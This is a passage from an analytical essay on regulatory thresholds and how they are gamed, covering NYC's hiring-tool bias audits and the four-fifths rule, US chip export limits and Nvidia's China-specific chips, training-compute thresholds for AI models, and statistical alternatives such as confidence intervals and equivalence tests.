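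Auditors did not all calculate the ratio in the same way. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if every rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits were of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the auditor's method of combining data sometimes meant that groups were compared with a group other than the most selected one. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 42 per cent, dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives a ratio of 0.70, while dividing it by the middle rate gives 0.84.

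A low ratio can also mean different things for different tools. Gerchick and colleagues had to exclude a plagiarism detector because the people it "selected" were the ones it suspected of cheating. They also found apparently identical results in reports from several employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, probably because the employers shared pooled data. The 116 audits are therefore not all independent.

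Some auditors and vendors drew conclusions that the figures could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it did not know the race or sex of most of the people the tools had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

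### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race, their sex or both, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. The auditor has to publish their number but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

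s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The group's selection rate would be lowest if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the highest group's published rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and another 40 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio is 0.90. If all 40 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 90 out of 240, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. The ratio would rise to 1.08 if the tool had instead selected all 40 women.

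On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. It is very unlikely that everyone who skips a question belongs to one group, and impossible for this to be true of every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues therefore tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. In the example, 20 of the 40 would be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82, still above four-fifths. On this assumption, 28 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80.

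Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.80 and allow for the worst outcome among the missing applicants, so neither estimates how many tools really had a low ratio. The milder assumption may be too generous, since people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who answer. The exercise does show that a published ratio of 0.85 is often too uncertain to place a tool above or below 0.80.

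### Why an earlier study found so few low ratios

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Null Compliance*. In autumn 2023 they had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The search yielded 18 audit reports, 13 of them distinct. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers counted, about 2 per cent, were below 0.80. Wright and colleagues also give 96 per cent as the share of reports with ratios above the threshold, and Gerchick and colleagues repeat that figure as the share of ratios. The count of nine implies that nearly 98 per cent of ratios passed, but almost all of them passed on either figure.

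Most of the apparent conflict with the 53 per cent figure arises because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any low ratio, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios. The city's résumé-screening example would be among the 53 per cent because its ratio for 17 Native American women is low, although 22 of its 23 ratios, or 96 per cent, are above four-fifths. If every audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.80, 56 per cent of audits would have at least one low ratio.

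The samples also differed. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports from the law's first months, mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, while Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely and had another year of audits. The tools did not necessarily become less fair between the two studies.

Both studies depended on what employers chose to post. Wright and colleagues had some evidence for their suspicion that unfavourable results were missing. Several audit firms told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search. It did not reply to questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

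An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 could give evidence to a rejected applicant, whose lawsuit might cost the employer far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may advise clients to break the city's law for this reason.

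### Which tools the law covers

Most employers never have to make that choice, because they decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a model's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and education and experience 30 per cent each, the law covers the model. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, even though the model and its effect on applicants may hardly have changed.

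This is also a bright-line threshold, and it is easier to game than 0.80 because nobody outside the company can see the weights. An employer can say, and may believe, that its recruiters consider the whole application when they seldom read past the score. According to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Under the city's guidance, the law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, since the people it leaves out have not applied for a specific job.

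Of the 26 employers that answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not the kind the law covers. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, uses an exempt one, or is breaking the law. The small number of published audits therefore doesn't show whether most employers are obeying the law.

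Some employers responded by dropping the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others were avoiding them too. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. Local Law 144 doesn't require audits of human recruiters, so an employer that switches back to them no longer has to publish any ratios, even if its hiring rates differ widely between groups.

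### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

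The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, most of the calls never reached the right department. In one case the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also had little chance of spotting a violation, because when an employer's website showed no audit, they couldn't know whether one was required.

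The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers posted the results. The department took its list of companies from the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union researchers, who had looked for employers that published audits. Neither review could therefore identify employers that had failed to publish an audit, which are the ones most likely to be hiding something.

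The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check that employers renew their audits each year and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate all of the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Without those steps, the department's lack of evidence does little to show that violations are rare.

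It is unclear how much has changed since. Columbia News Service had found no enforcement actions by September 2024, and Timko and Schmidt describe them as rare throughout the review period. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still presenting the Comptroller's findings to employers as a notable development. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires further study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

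### Looking for ratios just above 0.80

If vendors were adjusting their models until they barely passed, the published ratios might bunch just above 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues plotted the ratios and counted those below 0.80, as did Wright and colleagues, but neither study reports a test for bunching. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run one.

An excess of published ratios just above 0.80 would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 tools initially have ratios between 0.75 and 0.80 and another 20 have ratios between 0.80 and 0.85. If vendors adjust five of the weaker tools until they pass, employers will publish 15 ratios in the lower band and 25 in the upper one. If employers instead withhold eight of the low results, they will publish 12 and 20. In both cases, the upper band has about 1.67 times as many ratios as the lower one. A researcher could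 tell the two cases apart only by knowing how many tools there were originally, and null compliance hides that number.

The audits may also measure a different ratio from the one a vendor adjusted. A model can reach 0.80 on the vendor's own data and 0.74 or 0.91 with a client's applicants, which would scatter the published figures and hide any bunching. The above-median rule makes the target easier to hit for vendors that know about it. In 2020, Pymetrics was already checking that its models reached 0.80 when the top half of players passed, the same comparison the city later chose for scoring tools.

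The absence of low ratios between men and women is consistent with vendors adjusting their models, since sex is among the characteristics they have long tested. Group size could explain it equally well. Men and women are usually the two largest groups in an audit, so their ratio is much less likely than the others to fall below 0.80 by chance. Researchers would need the ratios from before and after each adjustment to distinguish these explanations, but Local Law 144 requires employers to publish only the final one.

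## Computing-power limits on chips and models

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a vendor adjusted a hiring model until it reached 0.80, but a chip maker's adjustments are easier to see because it publishes its products' speeds, which anyone can compare with the legal limit. The United States has restricted computer exports by speed for decades, and companies and foreign buyers have repeatedly found ways to stay below the limit. Several governments now use a related figure, the number of operations used in training, to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny.

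### The computers of the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to send the fastest ones to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. The rating was calculated on paper, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, pointed out in 1998 that it did not show how well a machine actually performed on any particular task.

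Presidents repeatedly raised the performance limit for exporting computers without a licence because ordinary computers kept passing it. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) counted five revisions since 1993. In January 1996, a civilian buyer in China could get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The limit was 28,000 by August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that in January 2002 the president announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000, about 27 times the limit six years earlier.

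Foreign buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster instead of waiting for these increases. By 2000, engineers had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, none of which needed a licence. A research centre in India had such a cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another government laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. A Commerce Department advisory committee looked at three other ways to measure a single computer's performance, but none would have solved the problem of clusters.

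The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS with a new formula. The old one counted simple operations that cheap processors had become very good at, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by a factor of two. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic and weighted it by type of machine. Vector computers, specialised machines that the government considered more important for national security, had a weight of 0.9, and other machines 0.3. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 teraflops and any other machine at 2.5. Officials considered what Chinese clusters could already do when they set the limit.

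The bureau kept some old limits when it changed units. To convert them, it found a chip with the old score, calculated its new score and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. The bureau also admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure in its procedures for handling licence applications while it raised the main limit several times.

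### Two limits for AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced limits for the chips that train AI models. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of these figures:

- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- **Interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips, apart from certain kinds of memory.

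The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation because a chip can do more operations per second if each one is less precise. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Interconnect speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results.

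Even these physical quantities needed agreed methods of measurement. The 2022 rule used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Companies complained that there were several ways to count operations. The bureau agreed and rewrote its instructions a year later.

The A100, a chip from the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, was just over the processing limit. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and has an interconnect speed of exactly 600. The bureau apparently based its limits on this chip.

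### Nvidia's chips for China

The rule did not cover chips that fell below either limit, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two figures. It made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the interconnect of the A100 and the newer H100 to 400 gigabytes per second. The next table uses the specifications of Nvidia's data-centre chips and gives both speeds in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect speed | Memory bandwidth | When it first needed a licence for China |
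|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |

The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance, yet Nvidia could still sell it without a licence. A slower interconnect makes training less efficient, but engineers can work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. The model matched leading American models on many tests.

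The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* described the A800 and H800 as "workarounds". Nvidia had obeyed the law, and the bureau had intended to allow some sales below the limits to avoid interfering unduly with trade. But the bureau had also wanted to restrict China's ability to develop advanced AI, and allowing sales of a chip with all of the H100's processing power did little to further that aim. The H800 is therefore a clear example of threshold gaming.

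### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the interconnect test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test's threshold, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the new rule, any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and Nvidia told investors that the A800 and H800 were among those affected.

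The Bureau of Industry and Security also added a test of performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. The bureau wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together, the same problem that clustering had posed in the 1990s. It said in a press release that the test would "preempt future workarounds".

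Suppose a company divides a chip with the A100's score of 4,992 and area of 826 square millimetres into equal parts. If it makes three, each part scores 1,664 and keeps the original density of about 6.0, so it still needs a licence. If it makes four, each part scores 1,248, which is below the minimum of 1,600. The density test makes this workaround more expensive because the buyer has to connect more chips, but the workaround is still possible.

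For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, the bureau required exporters to notify it first, which gave officials 25 days to object. This rule covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, scores about 2,370 and has an area of about 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. It therefore fell just below the notification thresholds and well below the licence thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported that by February 2024 Nvidia had started shipping products to China that did not require a licence.

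Nvidia did the same with its gaming products. Chips not marketed for data centres were exempt from the licence requirement if they scored less than 4,800. The RTX 4090 graphics card scores about 5,300, so it needed a licence. Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,700.

Nvidia cut back the H20 much more than the H800. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, which makes it a poor choice for training large models. But the bureau had restricted processing performance while leaving memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, almost untouched. The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, which helps when a finished model is answering questions, because a chip may have to read the whole model from memory to produce each word or part of a word for a single user. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read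 it about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times.

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip makers not to redesign chips around a particular limit. If a redesign enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict the H20 until sixteen months later, under a new administration.

### From limits to licences

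On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. Officials brought back interconnect speed as a criterion eighteen months after dropping it, and added memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had ignored. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia 2025).

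In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). It granted some licences in August, but Nvidia made only about $60 million in sales under them. On 8 December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra.

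The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials used to presume that they would refuse such licences, but they now consider each application for China individually if the chip has a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a processing performance of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, and a bandwidth of 4,800. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, which has a processing performance of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The bureau seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the earlier limits.

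The bureau attached conditions that do not depend on speed. A company may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and must show that the exports will not make American buyers wait longer. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the bureau no longer relies on the manufacturer's published specifications alone. Buyers must screen their customers. Exporters must list remote users in China and several other countries, because a company can use a chip over the internet without importing it, which no limit on chips can prevent.

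By November 2026 the US government had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to export. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) took these figures from records released by a congressional committee, but could not establish how many chips had arrived. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter. A few days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's older chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

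### 10²⁶ operations

Limits on AI models use training compute, the total number of operations a developer performs to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for each of the model's internal settings, or parameters, for each word or part of a word in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

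In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time. That threshold was to apply only until the commerce secretary defined the technical conditions. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

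Other lawmakers had already copied the number. California's legislature put 10²⁶ in a safety bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", the same phrase Lawrence Livermore's analysts had used about MTOPS. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers of models above the same threshold to publish information about them and report serious incidents. It adds further duties for companies with annual revenue over $500 million. New York's legislature also used 10²⁶ in its RAISE Act in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it in a January 2025 export rule on AI models themselves, but said in May that it would rescind the rule.

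The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities that create "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

All of these thresholds trigger further duties and do not ban anything.

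### Why the count becomes a worse guide

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At fourteen months, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵, still far below the American threshold.

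DeepSeek's V3 shows how quickly a computing-power threshold can become outdated. By the usual formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 five months earlier. V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, yet it is well below the European threshold, which Llama exceeds.

A developer can also improve a model's answers by running more computation each time someone uses it. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition when it made one attempt at each. With the same training compute, the figure rose to 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 per cent when OpenAI used another program to choose among 1,000 attempts.

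Lawmakers have dealt with part of this problem by defining training broadly. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training, and the European Commission's guidelines also count computation used to produce artificial training data. But neither threshold includes the computation a model uses to answer customers' questions.

### Do developers aim below the line?

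There is no good public evidence that any developer has kept a model's training just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations to avoid these rules, though it would be easy to do. For example, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 55 trillion tokens would take 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, while training it on 56 trillion would take more than 10²⁶.

The leading companies have had strong commercial reasons to exceed the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Reporting duties cost little compared with a training run of that size, so few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid them. A smaller company just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would gain more by staying there, because the European duties are heavier and would take up a larger share of its budget.

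Low training compute is also weak evidence that a developer is avoiding a threshold, since efficient training lowers compute too. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from improving models after their initial training. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot check whether models cluster below a threshold.

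### The case for counting operations

Training compute is a practical basis for rules because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas safety tests require an existing model. For example, a developer that has reserved 30,000 H100s for three months knows it will use around 10²⁶ operations. The chips and electricity also leave records that an inspector could check.

Few developers can afford to train a model that crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at about 40 per cent of its maximum speed, that much computing costs roughly $140 million. University researchers and most start-ups therefore don't have to prove that their models are harmless. This exemption is useful, but the cost of crossing a fixed threshold falls as chips improve.

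Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that these advantages make training compute the best available first filter, as long as regulators then use other evidence to decide which precautions a model needs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected to such proposals that same year, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker is right that a fixed threshold will miss capable models that took little computation to train, but it can still be worth having if regulators can also examine models below it. The European Commission can designate such a model after considering its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. SB 53 gives California's officials no similar power, so none of the law's duties would apply to an efficient model like V3.

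### Who can change the number

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Even with an update clause, regulators must decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the answer depends on its aim. A threshold meant to catch every model as capable as the best ones of 2023 should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models should rise as developers spend more. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by the middle of 2025, so the Commission may face pressure to raise its threshold while critics give good reasons to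 lower it.

The older computer limits suggest that a duty to explain changes is hard to enforce, since the limits rose even though GAO repeatedly found fault with the required reports. From 1998, a president who wanted to raise the limit for countries such as China had to report to Congress on whether similar computers were available abroad, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. In 2000 GAO found that the reports ignored clusters, covered only some military uses, and did not explain the effects on security. It again asked for a more thorough analysis in 2002, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the switch to weighted teraflops did not fully meet the requirements either.

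### A response the regulator could see

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip rule about a year after issuing it. Federal agencies have kept the four-fifths figure unchanged since 1978, although critics identified its main weaknesses almost immediately. One reason is that the bureau had far better information. A handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and everyone could read the A800's interconnect speed and see which limit Nvidia had designed it around. By contrast, an employer doesn't have to disclose that it lowered a cut-off to raise its impact ratio.

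The bureau could also act alone, whereas four agencies had to agree on the Uniform Guidelines. It could act quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to ask for public comments first.

However, good information did not keep the rule tied to its original purpose. The 2023 revision closed a gap that chip makers had used, but the 2026 revision opened the way for chips with more than three times the processing performance that required a licence in 2022. Officials had changed their minds about how much computing power China should be able to buy. That question could not be settled by measurement, and the speed of the H200 was never in dispute.

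Training compute is closer to the impact ratio in that the company subject to the threshold also does the counting. A European developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, but a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ does not have to.

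## Alternatives to a single inherited number

The simplest way to improve the four-fifths rule is to report, next to the impact ratio, how far chance could have moved it. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 may have passed only by luck, whereas a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations has counted an actual quantity.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.90, well above four-fifths. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with these figures. A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so analysts usually work with its logarithm and convert back at the end:

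1. The standard error of the logarithm, which measures its typical chance variation, is √(1/36 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100), or about 0.181.
2. Multiplying 0.181 by 1.96 gives 0.355.
3. The natural logarithm of 0.90 is −0.105, so the interval for the logarithm runs from −0.460 to 0.249.
4. Converting back gives an interval for the ratio of 0.63 to 1.28.

The figures therefore fit a process that selects women at less than two-thirds of the men's rate, and they also fit one that favours women. More applicants would narrow the range:

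| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the employer almost certainly has a real gap that is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule, but 100 per group are too few to tell.

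New York City could require an interval beside every published ratio at almost no cost to auditors. But an interval doesn't settle what should happen next. The employer with 100 applicants of each sex will point out that its interval includes 1.0, and a rejected applicant's lawyer will point out that it includes 0.63. An employer that benefits from this ambiguity can keep its sample small so that the interval stays wide. The reform would also still rely on an inherited number, because the 95 per cent level is Fisher's convention.

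A regulator could go further and act only on gaps that are both statistically significant and large, as California did in 1972. This would remove many false alarms, including small firms that hired three men and two women and very large ones with selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent. But a firm would need to pass only one of the two tests to avoid action. An employer that selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women avoids it because the gap isn't significant, and may continue to do so if it reports each small office separately. An employer that selects 50 per cent of a million men and 41 per cent of a million women avoids it because its ratio is 0.82, although it selects 90,000 fewer women than men.

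### Making the firm prove that the gap is small

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, so a firm with little data usually passes. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The firm has to show that its data would be unlikely if the true ratio were 0.80 or lower. (A full equivalence test checks both directions, so that neither sex does much worse than the other.)

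The firm passes at the 5 per cent level if the logarithm of its ratio of selection rates, minus 1.645 standard errors, is above the logarithm of 0.80. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.90 but its lower limit is 0.67, so the firm fails. At the same selection rates, it would need about 640 applicants of each sex to pass.

Drug regulators use this approach for generic medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires a 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' absorption to lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. That works because a manufacturer can recruit more volunteers to narrow the interval, whereas a small employer can't produce more applicants. Even if an employer selected men and women at the same rate, it would need about 160 applicants of each sex to pass at a selection rate of 40 per cent, and about 2,100 of each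 at 5 per cent. Most small employers would therefore fail because they have too few applicants, unless a regulator let them combine several years of results or rely on a vendor's larger data set.

An advantage of the test is that it gives large vendors a reason to test on more people. They could still game it by adding applicants from jobs where their tool happens to treat the groups alike, or by testing again until the tool passes. A tool whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a 51 per cent chance of passing at least one of fourteen tests on separate samples. To detect repeated testing, a regulator would have to see the results of every test.

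### Checking predictions against outcomes

None of these statistics shows whether a tool can identify people who would do the job well. Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates but add three checks before an employer uses a model:

- **Predictive validity** is how closely the model's predictions match what happened, such as whether a worker stayed for two years.
- **Differential validity** is whether the predictions are less accurate for some groups than for others.
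- **Subgroup calibration** is whether people with the same score do equally well whatever their group.

Suppose that among past workers who would have scored 70 out of 100, 70 per cent of the men and 85 per cent of the women stayed for two years. The model's scores are too low for the women, so using a cut-off of 70 for both sexes will exclude some women who are more likely to stay than the men just above it, a problem that can't be detected from the impact ratio.

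The timing matters because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A developer has outcomes for everyone in its training data, but those records usually cover people whom some employer hired, so they also leave out applicants who never got a job. The checks also take time, since a firm that wants to predict two-year retention has to wait two years for each new set of results.

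A poor model can pass some of these checks. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants from one district would do a job well and 40 per cent from another, whatever their race. A model scores applicants only by district, giving 60 to those from the first and 40 to those from the second. Black and white applicants with the same score do equally well, so the model is calibrated. With a cut-off of 50, its decisions are correct for 60 per cent of applicants in each racial group, so its accuracy is equal too. But it rejects every good candidate from the second district. If 80 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants live in the first district, the impact ratio is 0.38. The old ratio is worth keeping in an audit because it can reveal a disparity that these two more sophisticated measures miss.

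Biased records are harder to deal with. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do a job well, but managers give good reviews to all 50 of those men and only 40 of those women. A model that reproduces the reviews perfectly will have perfect validity and calibration for both groups. Its impact ratio will be 0.80, so it will also pass the four-fifths test.

Raghavan and Kim suggest that firms document how they define success and compare the best model for each group. If the models for men and women differ greatly, similar men and women may have received different ratings. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that researchers have developed this comparison mainly for simple linear models, and that no technical method can fully detect biased records. A firm can also choose which outcome to predict after seeing the results, and a gap that looks unjustified when the model predicts sales may look justified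 when it predicts managers' ratings.

### Many equally accurate models

Another approach is to require firms to look for a better model, however good their current model's ratio is. The argument for this is based on model multiplicity, the finding that developers can usually build many equally accurate models that make different mistakes. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that misjudges one of ten people. Ten models could have that same error rate, each wrong about a different person.

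Two equally accurate models can have very different impact ratios, depending on whom they misjudge. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified, and two models each judge 160 of the 200 people correctly. The first model's errors are passing 20 unqualified men and rejecting 20 qualified women, so 70 men and 30 women pass, and the ratio is 0.43. For each sex, the second model passes 10 unqualified people and rejects 10 qualified people, so 50 men and 50 women pass, and the ratio is 1.0.

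Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate but less discriminatory one almost always exists, and that employers, lenders and landlords should have a legal duty to look for it. Under the usual reading of Title VII, the plaintiff has to find the alternative. Black and colleagues would instead require the employer to show, as part of its defence, that it made a reasonable search before using the model. This is sensible because the developer already has the data and is comparing versions of the model, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computing power. But the duty would be new law. No court had considered it when they wrote, and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion increases the burden on plaintiffs.

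A developer searching for alternative models could change the inputs, the definition of success, the data cleaning or the training settings. The developer needs information on race and sex only to compare the finished models, and the article argues that this use should not count as treating anyone differently. In research it cites, Coston and colleagues varied a single stage of the process and found models whose accuracy was within 1 per cent of the original's and whose racial gap in selection rates was over 10 per cent smaller. An outside monitor of the lending company Upstart also found several models that performed comparably with less disparate impact on Black borrowers.

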